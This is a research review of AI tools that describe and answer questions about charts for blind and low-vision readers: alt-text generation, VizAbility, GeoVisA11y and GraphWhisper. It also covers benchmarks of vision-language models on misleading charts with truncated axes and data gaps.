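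But WCAG has no specific recommendations for data visualizations, as Duarte and colleagues point out, so it doesn't tell authors to mention a truncated axis or a data gap. Its general requirement, that alt text serve the same purpose as the chart, doesn't clearly require this either. The two figures work well if the home-sales chart is meant to report sales, but if it is meant to make the increase look impressive, an equivalent text would have to be misleading too. An author could reasonably claim to meet the standard without mentioning the axis. Experts have written a separate set of chart guidelines, Chartability, to supply the missing recommendations. AutoVizuA11y follows the parts that concern screen-reader users, but its prompt still leaves out the axes.

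### Checking the text before publication

A sighted editor can compare a generated description with the chart before screen-reader users hear it. AutoVizuA11y lets developers replace the model's text with their own, but it doesn't require them to read the generated text before publishing.

When people do review AI descriptions, they may not look closely. *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026) studied staff whose job includes making course materials accessible, and found that they did little to evaluate the AI's text or control what it produced. People may also put in less effort when they start with a draft. McNutt and colleagues cite an earlier study of PowerPoint in which people who started from automatic alt text wrote worse descriptions than people who started from scratch.

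The tool in *Alt4Blind* (Moured, Farooqui and colleagues, 2024) finds three similar charts and shows the chart's author the alt text that people wrote for them, instead of generating a draft. All six testers produced detailed descriptions, and the three without accessibility experience found it especially useful to copy sentences from the examples. However, a copied sentence about another chart's axis may be false for the new chart. Moured and colleagues don't describe any of the testers as blind, and they say that future studies should include blind people.

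Vannini and colleagues used a better check for the sample descriptions they wrote. One of them tried to sketch each chart from its description alone, which makes omissions easier to notice. If the description of the home-sales chart doesn't say where the axis starts, the person sketching it will probably start at zero, and the bars will look very different from the original.

Blind readers can't do this comparison themselves. When Vannini and colleagues asked five visually impaired people to rate 12 of the model's descriptions, they left out correctness and completeness because judging these requires seeing the chart and its data. They asked instead about "perceived completeness", meaning whether a description seemed to cover everything important. Participants gave high ratings when they could picture the main trends. They would probably have rated the description of steadily rising library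 visits highly, despite the missing years.

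## VizAbility: asking questions of a chart whose data are available

Alt text can't answer questions from a reader who doubts that it covers everything. With chart question answering, the reader asks about a chart in ordinary language and a program replies. A program that has the chart specification could in principle tell a blind reader that the home-sales axis starts at 15,000, or that the library has no counts for 2018 to 2020. But it will usually do so only if the reader asks, so what readers ask about matters.

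### The questions 24 people asked

Kim, Srinivasan and colleagues collected such questions in a Wizard-of-Oz study, *Exploring Chart Question Answering for Blind and Low Vision Users* (2023). Participants believed an AI system was answering them, but a researcher chose the answers from a prepared sheet and read them aloud. The 24 participants, 21 blind and three with low vision, used screen readers every day. They explored four charts based on online news: a line chart of US homes for sale, a bar chart of global temperature anomalies (departures from a reference temperature), a scatter plot of life expectancy and GDP per person, and a world map of COVID-19 vaccination. All four had alt text, and each participant also got data tables for two of them.

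The researcher invited participants to ask any questions that came to mind and encouraged them to keep going when they got stuck. Participants asked 979 questions, or about 41 each, and 715 (73%) were about the data. They most often wanted the highest or lowest value (139 questions), a single value (137), or a calculation on part of the data, such as the number of South American countries on the map (131). The other 264 questions were mostly about context, such as what GDP means or where the data came from, and the chart's layout, such as what the horizontal axis shows or what red stands for.

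People asked the same kinds of questions whether or not they had a data table. Those who had one still asked for values they could have found in it, perhaps because asking was quicker.

The prepared sheet covered 60% of the questions. For the rest, the researcher said the system did not know the answer. In 37 cases, the participant had misunderstood the chart. One participant thought the line chart showed house prices instead of the number of houses, and kept asking about prices. Kim and colleagues point out that sighted people can correct such a mistake by looking at the chart, and can test a system with questions whose answers they can see. So they argue that a system for blind readers should be quicker to say it can't answer.

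### From specification to answer

Gorniak, Wei and colleagues used these questions to build and test the system they present in *VizAbility* (2024). The system needs the chart's Vega-Lite specification, which the open-source program Olli turns into a text tree like the one Zong and colleagues proposed. Users move through the tree with the arrow keys and can open a table of the values in any interval. VizAbility tracks their position, so someone who has stopped at one category can ask for "an average" without naming it.

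When a user types or speaks a question, a language model first uses the text of the tree to make it more specific. For example, it turned a question about parts of North America "not in the 80 to 100 percent range" into one about countries below 80%. A model then assigns the question to one of four classes, using a definition of each class and the four most similar stored examples of earlier questions. The class determines how VizAbility finds the answer.

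| Class | Example | How VizAbility answers |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical | What is the highest positive anomaly? | A model writes code and runs it on the chart's data. |
| Visual | What color is North America? | The same, using a column that gives the color of each data point. |
| Contextual | What is a scatterplot? | A model searches the web, with a short description of the chart as background. |
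| Navigational | How can I get to the X-axis? | A model identifies the start and destination in the tree, and a search algorithm works out which keys to press. |

For analytical and visual questions, the model also gets the text of the tree. VizAbility repeats the question along with its answer and gives the answer's source, such as the data or the web. If it can't answer, it suggests two reworded questions.

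All of this depends on having the chart's specification. Gorniak and colleagues acknowledge that VizAbility may not work directly with charts now on the web, and they hope to build it into charting software. Other systems, such as GraphWhisper, work from the image alone.

### How good the answers were

Gorniak and colleagues added 48 navigational questions generated by GPT-4 to the 979 real ones. They used 80% of the questions for testing and the other 20% for validation and as a source of examples for classification. VizAbility classified 87.39% of the test questions correctly. It did worst with contextual questions, recognizing only 64 of 95. For example, it classified "What is the source of this data?" as analytical, which would send the model to the data file instead of the web. All the questions were about the same four charts, so the result may not hold for a new chart.

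Two researchers then compared VizAbility's answers with reference answers that people had written, and rated 82.5% of VizAbility's answers good or very good. Gorniak and colleagues also gave images of the charts to GPT-4 with vision, a vision-language model, and asked it the same questions except the navigational ones. GPT-4 graded those answers, and it was stricter than the researchers, so a fair comparison of the two systems has to use the grades GPT-4 gave VizAbility, which the paper also reports.

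| System | Grader | Questions | Very good | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VizAbility | Two researchers | 817 | 77.36% | 5.14% |
| VizAbility | GPT-4 | 817 | 62.42% | 12.85% |
| GPT-4 with vision | GPT-4 | 777 | 29.86% | 10.55% |

(The paper's introduction gives slightly lower figures for GPT-4 with vision, 27.96% and 10.10%.)

Gorniak and colleagues compare the 29.86% with the researchers' 77.36%, a gap of more than 47 percentage points. When the same grader rates both, the gap is about 33 points. VizAbility's score also includes 40 navigational questions that the other model didn't get. Even if GPT-4 rated all 40 answers very good, VizAbility would still score about 60% on the remaining questions, twice the other model's share. So having the data helped a great deal, though less than the paper's comparison suggests. Newer vision-language models would probably narrow the gap further.

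GPT-4's stricter grades are sometimes fairer than the researchers'. When asked for the highest vaccination rate in Africa, VizAbility named Rwanda but did not give the rate. The researchers rated this answer very good, while GPT-4 rated it good because the percentage was missing.

VizAbility did much worse with questions that the chart's data can't answer. Asked which country had the fewest vaccinations, it named Burundi, although the map shows percentages of each population, not numbers of vaccinations. The researchers rated 87% of its answers to the 671 answerable questions very good. Judging by the published totals, only 48 of its 146 answers to unanswerable questions, about a third, got that rating. This weakness matters when a chart has missing data. If a reader asks "How many people visited the library in 2019?" and there is no figure for that year, the answer needs to say so.

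### Six people try VizAbility

Gorniak and colleagues also tested an early version with six BLV people in hour-long video calls. Each chose one of the four charts and explored the tree, then tried the question answering, at first without instructions. After using the tree, two participants could say only which variables were on the axes.

When using the question answering, five of the six participants began by asking about the data, such as Haiti's vaccination rate. Four did not know they could ask broader questions. After the moderator explained the four classes of question, participants asked more varied ones. One asked for the temperature for 2020 and then for the color of that year's bar, and worked out that red meant a positive anomaly. Participants rated the usefulness of the tree and the question answering at about 3 out of 5 each, and that of the complete system at 4 or 5.

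One participant caught a wrong answer when she asked what "temporal polarity", a label in the temperature chart, meant and got a definition from linguistics. VizAbility had told her that the answer came from the internet, which helped her see what had gone wrong, and she rephrased the question. But a definition from linguistics is obviously out of place in an answer about temperatures, and the study did not test whether participants would notice a wrong number or a missing year.

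### What a reader has to suspect

The two papers quote dozens of questions, but none about whether a value axis starts at zero or whether any years have no data. The full set of 979 questions may include some. Kim and colleagues list "origin" and "baseline" among the words participants used for axes and ranges. The closest quoted questions are about the interval on the vertical axis, whether the horizontal axis is linear or logarithmic, how many years it covers, and whether New Zealand is on the map. One participant asked where the line begins, but the researcher couldn't answer. For the chart in the MIT study, an answer to that question would have revealed the late start of Google's share price.

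Participants also had little reason to ask about the axes, because the alt text already gave their ranges. For example, it said the axis for homes for sale ran from 250,000 to 1.5 million, so participants could hear that it started above zero. Several participants said they based their questions on what the alt text had left out, but readers can notice an omission only if they expected the description to include that information, such as the value for a particular country.

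One reader noticed that the homes-for-sale data seemed to start in 2014 in one source and 2015 in another, and asked about it. Kim and colleagues label the vaccination map as showing people with at least one dose, but the alt text they gave participants says "fully vaccinated". These are different quantities, so one description must be wrong. A sighted reader could compare the alt text with the map's title. Neither paper reports that a participant questioned the wording, and one of VizAbility's published answers also refers to "fully vaccinated people".

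A reader who asks for the library chart's 2019 figure will discover the data gap by accident if the system reports that the figure is missing, but a reader who asks for the highest count or the average will not. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study asked whether there was "any decreasing trend for a short period of time" or the values always rose. For the library chart, a program could answer this by comparing each count with the previous one, find four rising counts, and reply that visits always rose. A reader careful enough to ask about exceptions would then be more confident in a claim that nobody can check for 2018 to 2020.

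Readers are even less likely to discover by accident where the home-sales axis starts, because no question about the sales figures would reveal it. A reader might ask whether the 2016 bar is much taller than the 2015 bar. VizAbility's data file contains the bars' values and colors but not their heights, so the model could easily calculate the 5% difference in sales and say no, even though the 2016 bar is drawn more than twice as tall. To find out where the axis starts, the model would have to use the text of the tree, which it is most likely to do if the reader asks about the axis directly.

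Even a suspicious reader can't learn some facts by asking questions, because VizAbility gives the model the data that the chart displays, which may differ from the original dataset. If the library had filtered out its visitor counts for 2018 to 2020 because they were embarrassing, the model would get the same four counts as if the counter had broken. The model could report the gap but not the reason for it.

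### GeoVisA11y: the same approach for maps

*GeoVisA11y* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) applies question answering to interactive maps of the United States that show values by color. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, classifies each question, and a database or statistical program then answers most questions about the data. To describe a pattern, for example, the program tests whether states with high or low values cluster more than chance would explain. The language model uses what it learned in training to answer questions about general knowledge and about states' shapes and neighbors. Users can also move from state to state with the arrow keys.

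Six blind screen-reader users and six sighted people used GeoVisA11y to decide which states should get funding to improve internet access. Two blind and several sighted participants also did a second task on home heating. Participants asked 346 questions in total, and the system answered 83.8% correctly. Five of the six blind participants made reasonable funding choices, and both groups chose Mississippi most often. One sighted participant thought New Mexico, rather than West Virginia, had the highest percentage of underserved people. Li and colleagues suspect that New Mexico's size on the map misled this person. Users can avoid that mistake by asking the database for the highest value.

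No blind participant asked about the legend or about outliers, although the researchers had explained that the system could answer questions about both. The sighted participants didn't ask about the legend either, but they could see it. The legend on these maps serves as a value axis, showing which values each color stands for. A mapmaker who assigns very different colors to similar values can make small differences look large. The funding task didn't require anyone to check for this, so the lack of questions doesn't show that blind readers would ignore a legend they had reason to doubt.

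The map also covers only the 48 contiguous states. A sighted user can see that Alaska and Hawaii are missing, but a blind user who asks which state has the worst internet access will hear the worst of the 48, with no indication that two states were left out.

One blind participant did catch an error about geography. He asked for six neighboring states with poor broadband access and got Mississippi, Arkansas, Louisiana, West Virginia, Kentucky and Alabama. He knew roughly where West Virginia is, so he doubted that it was connected to the others, and he confirmed the mistake by moving across the map with the arrow keys. This check worked because the keyboard navigation uses the map's boundaries instead of the language model's answers. Someone who didn't know the geography would have had no reason to try it. Sound or braille can provide a similar check for charts.

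The study doesn't show how often users would miss such errors in everyday use, because the researchers pointed out wrong answers they spotted during the sessions. Li and colleagues conclude that blind participants generally trusted the system but had no easy way to verify its answers. One said she would ask Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, a few of the same questions and trust GeoVisA11y more if the answers matched. Another wanted links to sources. Unlike VizAbility, GeoVisA11y doesn't say whether an answer came from the data or the language model. The researchers left this out deliberately, partly because many answers combine the two and partly because warning about some answers might make users trust the others too much.

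### Suggesting the question

Both systems suggest questions to get users started. Gorniak and colleagues added this feature after their user study. A language model writes one question of each class from the perspective of a BLV reader. For the temperature chart, the questions were about the value for 2020, the colors, any patterns over the years, and how to get to the horizontal axis. These questions show people what the system can do, but they wouldn't lead anyone to notice a truncated axis or a data gap.

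A developer could add two fixed suggestions, "Does the value axis start at zero?" and "Are any periods missing?" Readers would then not have to think of these questions, but they would still have to choose them, probably for many charts where nothing is wrong. A program with access to the chart's specification could instead run both checks and tell the reader what it found, as publishers would under the two alt-text rules.

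## GraphWhisper: asking questions of a chart that exists only as an image

VizAbility needs a chart's specification, but many charts in news articles and papers are JPEG or PNG images without one. *Making Charts Speak* (Das, Tarun and Mueller, 2026) presents GraphWhisper, which prompts a vision-language model to extract the data from such images and analyze it. Users hear an automatic summary, ask questions by voice or text, and get suggestions for further questions. GraphWhisper also reports its confidence in plain language.

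GraphWhisper's reported results are far better than those of GPT-4 with vision in the VizAbility tests. It correctly answered 52 of 53 questions on a standard test of chart reading, and 94% of the questions that 15 BLV people asked. But neither figure covers information in a chart that nobody asked about.

### From the picture to a table

GraphWhisper extends a prompt that the same three researchers published in *Charts-of-Thought* (2025). They suspected that models did badly on charts because of how they approached the task. People usually find the axes, read off the values and only then compare or calculate, so the prompt sets the model four tasks in a similar order:

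1. List every number on both axes, then put all the data points into a table.
2. Sort the table from the highest value to the lowest.
3. Compare each entry with the chart and correct any mistakes.
4. Answer the question using only the corrected table.

One test question asked in how many months coffee beans were cheaper than in December 2014. The correct answer was 12. Three models answered 5, 9 and 9 with an ordinary prompt, and 11, 12 and 12 with the new one. When the researchers removed the instruction to make a table during development, accuracy fell by 18%.

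According to a review on the accessibility site A11y Paradise, GraphWhisper's model first classifies the chart as one of twelve types, such as line, pie or stacked bar. It then follows an extraction procedure for that type, which includes arithmetic checks.

Tonglet and colleagues found that making a table first protects the answers from some misleading designs. But the table doesn't preserve how the chart was drawn. For the home-sales chart, the first task of the 2025 prompt has the model write down the axis labels, including 15,000, where the axis starts. The last task then restricts the model to the table, which contains two years and two sales figures, so a model that follows the prompt exactly can't use the axis's starting point in its answer.

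With the library chart, an error may enter earlier, when a model that has to list all the data points reads values for 2018 to 2020 off the line and puts them in the table. Comparing the table with the chart won't expose these values, because they match the line. GraphWhisper's procedure for line charts may handle this better, but the review describes no step that checks for missing periods or reports where an axis starts.

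### What the arithmetic checks can catch

The review gives three examples of the checks. The first is that the slices of a pie chart must add up to 360 degrees. If the model reads four slices as 140, 100, 60 and 40 degrees, the total is only 340, so it has misread a slice or missed one. The check won't catch two errors that cancel out, or two slices with their labels swapped.

Similarly, the values in a percentage chart must add up to 100%. This check can't reveal what the publisher left out. If a fifth of the people in a survey gave no answer, and the publisher dropped them and recalculated the other shares, the new shares would still add up to 100% and the reading would pass. The check could also hide an error in the chart itself. If the printed percentages on a pie chart add up to 110%, a sighted reader can see that something is wrong, but a model that has to reach 100% might adjust the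 numbers instead of reporting the problem.

For stacked charts, the model subtracts a segment's lower edge from its upper edge, so it reports a segment that runs from 30 to 45 as 15 rather than 45. This subtraction can cause an error when the axis is truncated. If the axis starts at 20 and the bottom segment ends at 50, subtracting gives 30, but the segment's real value is 50 because it starts at zero, below the visible part of the chart.

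Because ordinary bar and line charts have no total that their values must add up to, none of these checks applies to the home sales or library visits charts. The checks test whether the extracted numbers are consistent with one another, so they can't detect a truncated axis or a data gap.

### What 52 out of 53 means

The Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT) is a 2017 test for people, with 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 types of chart. The questions cover eight tasks, such as reading a value, finding the highest one and recognizing a trend. The usual scoring method penalizes wrong answers to discourage guessing.

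In early 2024, Bendeck and Stasko gave GPT-4 the test (*An Empirical Evaluation of the GPT-4 Multimodal Language Model on Visualization Literacy*, 2024). It scored 19.67, which is at about the 16th percentile of people. It was good at trends but correctly answered only three of the 13 questions about individual values. Models have improved a great deal since then. The first three rows below come from Das and colleagues, and the last comes from the GraphWhisper review.

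| Test-taker | Correct answers (of 53) | Score after guessing penalty |
|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 34.72 | 28.82 |
| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 29.33 | 19.67 |
| Claude 3.7, Charts-of-Thought prompt | 51 | 50.17 |
| Claude 4.5, GraphWhisper prompt | 52 | – |

The review compares GraphWhisper's 98.1% with the earlier 50.17 and the human 28.82, but only the last two scores include the penalty. Counting only correct answers, GraphWhisper got one more question right than the older prompt and about 17 more than the average person. It also used a newer model, so the new prompt may not explain the extra correct answer. According to the review, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 also improved with the new prompt, which is better evidence that it helps.

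GraphWhisper's twelve chart types are the same twelve in VLAT, so the system has a procedure for every chart in the test. Models may also have seen the test during training. In the 2025 study, GPT-4.5 answered nine questions in the exact words of the published answers. Das and colleagues therefore redrew the charts with new data and changed the questions to match. Claude 3.7 scored 49.44 on this version, so it can't have relied much on memory.

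The same prompt did less well on a larger set of 629 questions about bar and line charts, where Claude 3.7 got 70% right without the data. In 2024, GPT-4, an older model, got 31% right on this set from the images alone, but outperformed Claude with 87% when it also had the data. Some of Claude's mistakes involved unusual scales or axes that did not start at zero.

The scoring for this set also accepted any number within 5% of the true value. Suppose the home-sales chart started at zero, and a model read 16,200 sales for 2015 and 15,600 for 2016. Both readings would count as correct, even though they show sales falling when sales actually rose.

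VLAT does not test deceptive charts, so Bendeck and Stasko gave GPT-4 some separately. One pair of bar charts showed the same two values, the first on an axis starting at zero and the second on one starting at 81%. GPT-4 rated the difference between the bars 1 out of 5 on the first chart and 5 out of 5 on the second. Yet when asked whether the second chart used misleading tactics, it correctly named the truncated axis.

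GPT-4 also correctly answered all 18 questions about axes and titles in the larger set. So even in 2024, a BLV reader who asked where an axis started had a good chance of getting the right answer, but one who asked only how much the bars differed might have heard the chart's exaggeration repeated.

### Eleven wrong answers

The 15 BLV participants, recruited through the National Federation of the Blind in the US, tried GraphWhisper over Zoom in 45-minute sessions, using their own screen readers. They asked 185 questions, and GraphWhisper answered 174 correctly. It did about equally well on the four classes of question that Gorniak and colleagues used for VizAbility. The 11 wrong answers went to at most 11 people, so at least four participants heard only correct answers.

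Neither the paper's abstract nor the review states who judged the answers or whether any of the charts was misleading. Both matter for interpreting the 94%. A sighted judge who had only the library chart to check against would mark the invented figure of 58,000 visitors in 2019 correct. A session about home sales could also score 100% without any mention of the axis if nobody asked about it, because a judge can mark only the answers given.

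Participants would have had trouble spotting wrong answers. An image contains no data table to check against, and GraphWhisper, unlike VizAbility, has no text tree built from a specification. A participant could rephrase a question to see whether the answer changed, or notice that an answer conflicted with something they already knew. But if the model has misread a bar, it may well give the same wrong value when asked again.

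Poor images make this worse. The review reports that accuracy fell to 68% on compressed images below 150 dots per inch. A sighted person can see that a chart is blurry and treat its values with caution, but a BLV reader who saves a picture from a website may not know how sharp it is.

### How confident the system sounds

A confidence indicator could warn readers about a blurry image, and GraphWhisper's wording is probably easier to use than a numeric score. All 15 participants found the indicators helpful. But the indicators are only trustworthy if they express less confidence in wrong answers. Comparing the indicators for the 11 wrong answers with those for the 174 correct ones would test this. The abstract and the review don't include that comparison.

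Even a reliable indicator would show only how well the model has read the image. If the two sales figures are printed above the bars, the model can rightly be highly confident in them whether or not the axis is truncated. In the library chart, a sharp, unbroken line could make the model highly confident about the invented 2019 value, and a better image would make that value sound more convincing.

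### Why satisfied users can still be missing something

The 15 participants rated GraphWhisper on ease of use, quality of descriptions, usefulness, comparison with their usual methods, and overall satisfaction. The averages ranged from 4.87 to 5.0 out of 5. An average of 4.87 could come from 13 fives and two fours. The review advises caution about such high ratings after short sessions.

The participants who heard wrong answers must have given high ratings too, but the ratings can't show whether they missed the errors or didn't mind them much.

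As with the MIT rankings, an omission can't lower a rating unless the rater knows about it. Suppose two people each hear that visits to their local library rose steadily from 2016 to 2022, but one library counted visitors in all seven years and the other in only four. The sentence is equally clear to both people, so they have the same reason to be pleased with it. Someone who was also told about the three missing years might be less satisfied, because the description would be longer and would leave a question open.

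The comparison with usual methods has a similar weakness. For many charts, screen-reader users get nothing from their usual method, so even an incomplete description is a big improvement and deserves a high rating. To find out whether omissions matter to users, researchers would have to tell participants what was missing and ask for a second rating, or test what participants now believed about the chart.

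### A separate tool for finding misleaders

Two of GraphWhisper's three creators have also built *MisVisFix* (Das and Mueller, 2025), a tool that looks for misleading features in charts. It gives Claude and GPT models a list of 74 known chart problems. The prompt tells the models to examine the chart type, axes, colors and data before listing the problems they find. The tool classes a truncated axis as a major problem, explains why each problem is misleading and draws corrected versions of the chart. Das and Mueller report an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 would mean no missed problems and no false alarms.

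Users work with MisVisFix by sight, hovering over a problem to highlight the part of the chart it affects and comparing the original with the corrected versions side by side. Das and Mueller evaluated it with visualization experts and developers of fact-checking tools.

Both tools work from images, so GraphWhisper could run the same search before its first summary and begin that summary with any major problem it finds. A reader could then learn about the home-sales axis without having to ask. The library chart would still be difficult, because the image may contain no sign of the missing counts. MisVisFix lets users upload the original data when extraction from the image fails, but someone who comes across a chart in a news article rarely has the data.

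## Tests of vision-language models on misleading charts

MisVisFix prompts its models to look for problems. People who ask about a chart usually give no such hint, because they don't suspect anything is wrong with it. Several research teams have therefore tested how models answer ordinary questions about misleading charts.

### The same data drawn twice

A model that gives a wrong answer about a misleading chart might have misread a sound chart of the same data too. To isolate the effect of the misleading design, *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses 800 pairs of charts, or 1,600 images, made with real-world data from ChartQA, a standard test of chart reading. Both charts in a pair show the same data, but only one has a misleading design feature. There are 100 pairs for each of eight kinds of misleading design: truncated axes, inverted axes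 (which make a rise look like a fall), stretched or flattened charts, double axes, 3D pie charts, bubbles that exaggerate values, unsuitable chart types and confusing map colors.

The model sees one chart at a time and answers a question with seven ordered options. When the chart has a truncated axis, the question is how much two bars' values differ. A program works out the correct option from the data. In one pair, the revenues of Manchester United and Liverpool differ by about 15%, so option 3 is correct. Nothing in the question suggests that the chart might be misleading.

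The Deception Score measures how much further the model's answers are from the correct ones when the chart is misleading:

$$\text{Deception Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(|M_i - G_i| - |O_i - G_i|\right)$$

*N* is the number of pairs, *G* is the correct option, *O* is the model's answer for the original, sound chart, and *M* is its answer for the misleading one. Suppose the correct option is 3, and a model chooses 4 for the original chart and 6 for the misleading one. Its error grows from one option to three, so the pair contributes 2. If the correct option in a second pair is also 3 and the model chooses 5 both times, that pair contributes 0, and the average for the two pairs is 1. Scores can range from −6 to 6, and a negative score means the model did better with the misleading charts.

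As the second pair shows, a score of zero means only that the misleading design did not make the answers worse. They may still be wrong, which matters to a reader who has no other information about the chart.

The same team's earlier paper, *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025), analyzed more than 16,000 responses to 1,600 charts and found that misleading designs often fooled even advanced models. The 2026 study adds the score, more kinds of misleader and a possible remedy. Its ten models answered a question about every image twice, once directly and once after extracting the chart's data and structure, for a total of 32,000 responses.

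| Model | All misleaders | Truncated axis | Inverted axis | All misleaders, after extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.38 | 1.97 | 0.255 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 0.34 | 2.19 | 0.228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.135 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.323 | −0.09 | 1.99 | 0.211 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.530 | 0.53 | 2.43 | 0.395 |
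| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.251 | 0 | 2.57 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.561 | 0.63 | 2.61 | 0.339 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.638 | 0.66 | 2.09 | 0.513 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.621 | 0.15 | 2.11 | 0.365 |

Inverted axes misled the models by far the most and account for about half of GPT-4o's overall score. The scoring method partly explains this, because a model that mistakes a moderate increase for a moderate decrease is off by four options, while a truncated axis makes a difference look bigger without reversing it. A reversed trend is also the worse error for a BLV reader, because the description would say that something fell when it rose.

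Truncated axes changed the answers of seven of the ten models by a statistically significant amount. GPT-4o's score of 0.38 could mean it moved one option further from the truth on 38 of the 100 charts, or several options on fewer charts. The two Gemini models were hardly affected. Qwen3-VL 2B, the smallest model, scored exactly zero, probably because it gave the same answer to both charts in every pair. A model that ignored the charts and always chose option 4 would also score zero.

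The eight kinds of misleader don't include data gaps, although gaps would suit this design. For example, a test could plot the library's four visitor counts once with a break in the line and once without.

### Accuracy no better than guessing

Tonglet and colleagues measured accuracy instead. They gave 18 models 143 questions about misleading charts of 17 kinds. The models included GPT-4, GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 1.5, and open models such as Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5. Three of the 18 had special training on charts. The models averaged 25.6% accuracy, the same as random guessing, compared with about 49% on 124 questions about charts that were not misleading.

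How well models did on ordinary charts did not reliably predict how well they did on misleading ones. The two models that did best on one set of misleading charts came second and third from last on ChartQA, a benchmark of ordinary charts.

Average accuracy was 23.5% for truncated axes and 5.6% for missing data. The test had only one question on missing data, which one of the 18 models answered correctly, and this is far too little evidence to judge how well models handle data gaps.

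The models did somewhat better on real published charts (33.5%) than on two sets of charts with invented data (24% and 21%). Tonglet and colleagues suspect that the models had learned some of the facts in training and could answer without relying on the chart. Prior knowledge wouldn't help with new figures or obscure ones such as a town library's visitor counts.

In a second experiment, the models rated differences and trends from 1 to 6 for four pairs of charts, each pair showing the same data. Truncated axes significantly changed the ratings for the bar chart and the line chart, but a 3D pie chart and a misleading bubble chart had no significant effect. The average changes were similar to those of people in an earlier study. Choosing a word like "sharply" or "slightly" for a description involves the same kind of judgment, so a truncated axis could well affect a model's wording.

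### Answering from a table or a redrawn chart

Tonglet and colleagues tested six ways of protecting models from misleading charts, and two worked. They used three medium-sized open models that had all done worse than guessing.

The more effective method was to extract the chart's data into a table and have a second, text-only model answer the question from the table alone. This removes misleading features that exist only in the drawing, and it raised accuracy on misleading charts by 15.4 to 19.6 percentage points. Misleading features that remain in the table, such as a confusing order of items, still cause errors.

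The other method also starts with a table, but a language model then writes code to redraw the chart from it, and the first model answers from the new chart. The code uses the default settings of Matplotlib, a common charting library, which avoid inverted axes and uneven tick marks. Two of the three models improved significantly, though by less than with the table alone. If the code fails, the model gets the original chart, as happened with about a fifth of scatter plots and stacked bar charts.

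Both methods depend on the extracted table being right. Tonglet and colleagues couldn't check the tables directly, so they compared the ones that models extracted from misleading and sound charts of the same data. Only 4 of 56 pairs matched exactly. In one example, an inverted axis led to a table with the wrong trend. When two of the models answered from the table, extraction errors also lowered their accuracy on sound charts by up to 8.5 points. Redrawing the chart did not significantly lower accuracy on sound charts.

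Neither method would fix the library chart. The table may already contain invented counts. Even if it has only the four real counts, Matplotlib will normally draw another straight line from 2017 to 2021.

A description based on a redrawn chart could also confuse a BLV reader who is discussing the chart with a sighted colleague. For home sales, it might say that the two bars are almost equally tall, which is true of the redrawn chart but not of the one the colleague sees. The description would need to say that the chart was redrawn and explain how the original differs.

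The other four methods had little effect. A warning that named the misleader raised accuracy by at most 4.9 points, and the changes were not statistically significant. Giving the model the extracted axis labels hardly helped either. Giving it both the table and the original chart also made little difference, which suggests that these models kept relying on the picture.

Mahbub and colleagues had more success with a similar combination. The model first extracts a chart specification from the image, including the data, the axis ranges and, optionally, warnings about the design. It then answers using both the specification and the original chart. This lowered the Deception Score for eight of the ten models, with a 76% drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The specification contains more than a table does, and the models are newer, so it isn't clear which explains the better result.

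However, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL 2B did slightly worse overall with this step. For truncated axes, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.38 to 0.22, while Qwen3-VL 32B's rose from 0.15 to 0.30. A developer who adds such a step to a tool for BLV readers would need to test it with the tool's model and the misleaders that matter most.

Mahbub and colleagues suggest that people could inspect the extracted specification before they accept an answer. The specification is text, so a BLV reader could use a screen reader to look up where the axis starts. But it comes from the same model as the answer, so the reader can't use it to catch a value that the model misread.

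### Being misled and failing to name the misleader

Like GPT-4 in Bendeck and Stasko's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash could identify a misleader and still misread the chart because of it. It sometimes recorded an inverted axis correctly in its extraction step and then read the trend backwards. A model may also read the values correctly but fail to detect that the bars exaggerate them.

*Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced Misleading ChartQA, a test of how often misleaders mislead models. It has more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions about charts with 21 kinds of misleader. In each question, one wrong option is the answer the misleader suggests. A model that chooses it has probably been misled, while one that chooses another wrong option may have misread the chart for some other reason.

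They gave 605 of the questions to 16 models. The best, the open model InternVL2.5-78B, got 48% right. The table shows its results alongside those of the four commercial models tested and those expected from guessing.

| Model | Correct | Misleader's answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.4% | 25.4% | 49.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 48.0% | 32.0% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 38.4% | 26.7% |
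| o1 | 34.4% | 35.6% | 30.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.2% | 29.5% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31.1% | 25.5% | 43.5% |

GPT-4o chose the wrong answer suggested by the chart's misleading design more often than the correct one. Gemini 2.0 Flash got fewer questions right but chose the suggested wrong answer about as often as random guessing would, so most of its errors had other causes. The difference matters to someone who relies on a description, because errors caused by the design follow the chart's exaggeration and may serve the purposes of whoever drew it, while other errors could point in any direction.

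On charts with missing data, the 16 models averaged 25% correct and chose the answer the misleading design suggests 45% of the time. These charts were all maps, so the results don't show how models read a line graph that connects points across a gap. On charts with unsuitable axis ranges, which include truncated axes, the models averaged 29% correct and chose the misleading answer 33% of the time.

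Chen and colleagues then had the models find the misleading element before answering. Each model got a list of common chart errors, marked the suspicious part of the chart and explained what was wrong with it. It then answered the question using the original and marked charts. OpenAI's o1 improved from 34.4% to 42.7%, but InternVL2.5-78B gained less than one percentage point. In more than half of the failures the researchers inspected, the model had marked the wrong part of the chart. When a model marked and explained the right part, it still gave a wrong answer a third of the time.

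Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, used the same charts to test only whether models could name the misleaders. They gave Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash a list of misleaders with definitions and asked which ones, if any, applied to each chart. The test included 2,855 misleading charts and 285 corrected ones. All three models did poorly, although they had scored 80% to 94% on an adapted version of the VLAT chart-reading test. Claude had the lowest score on that test but was the best at naming misleaders.

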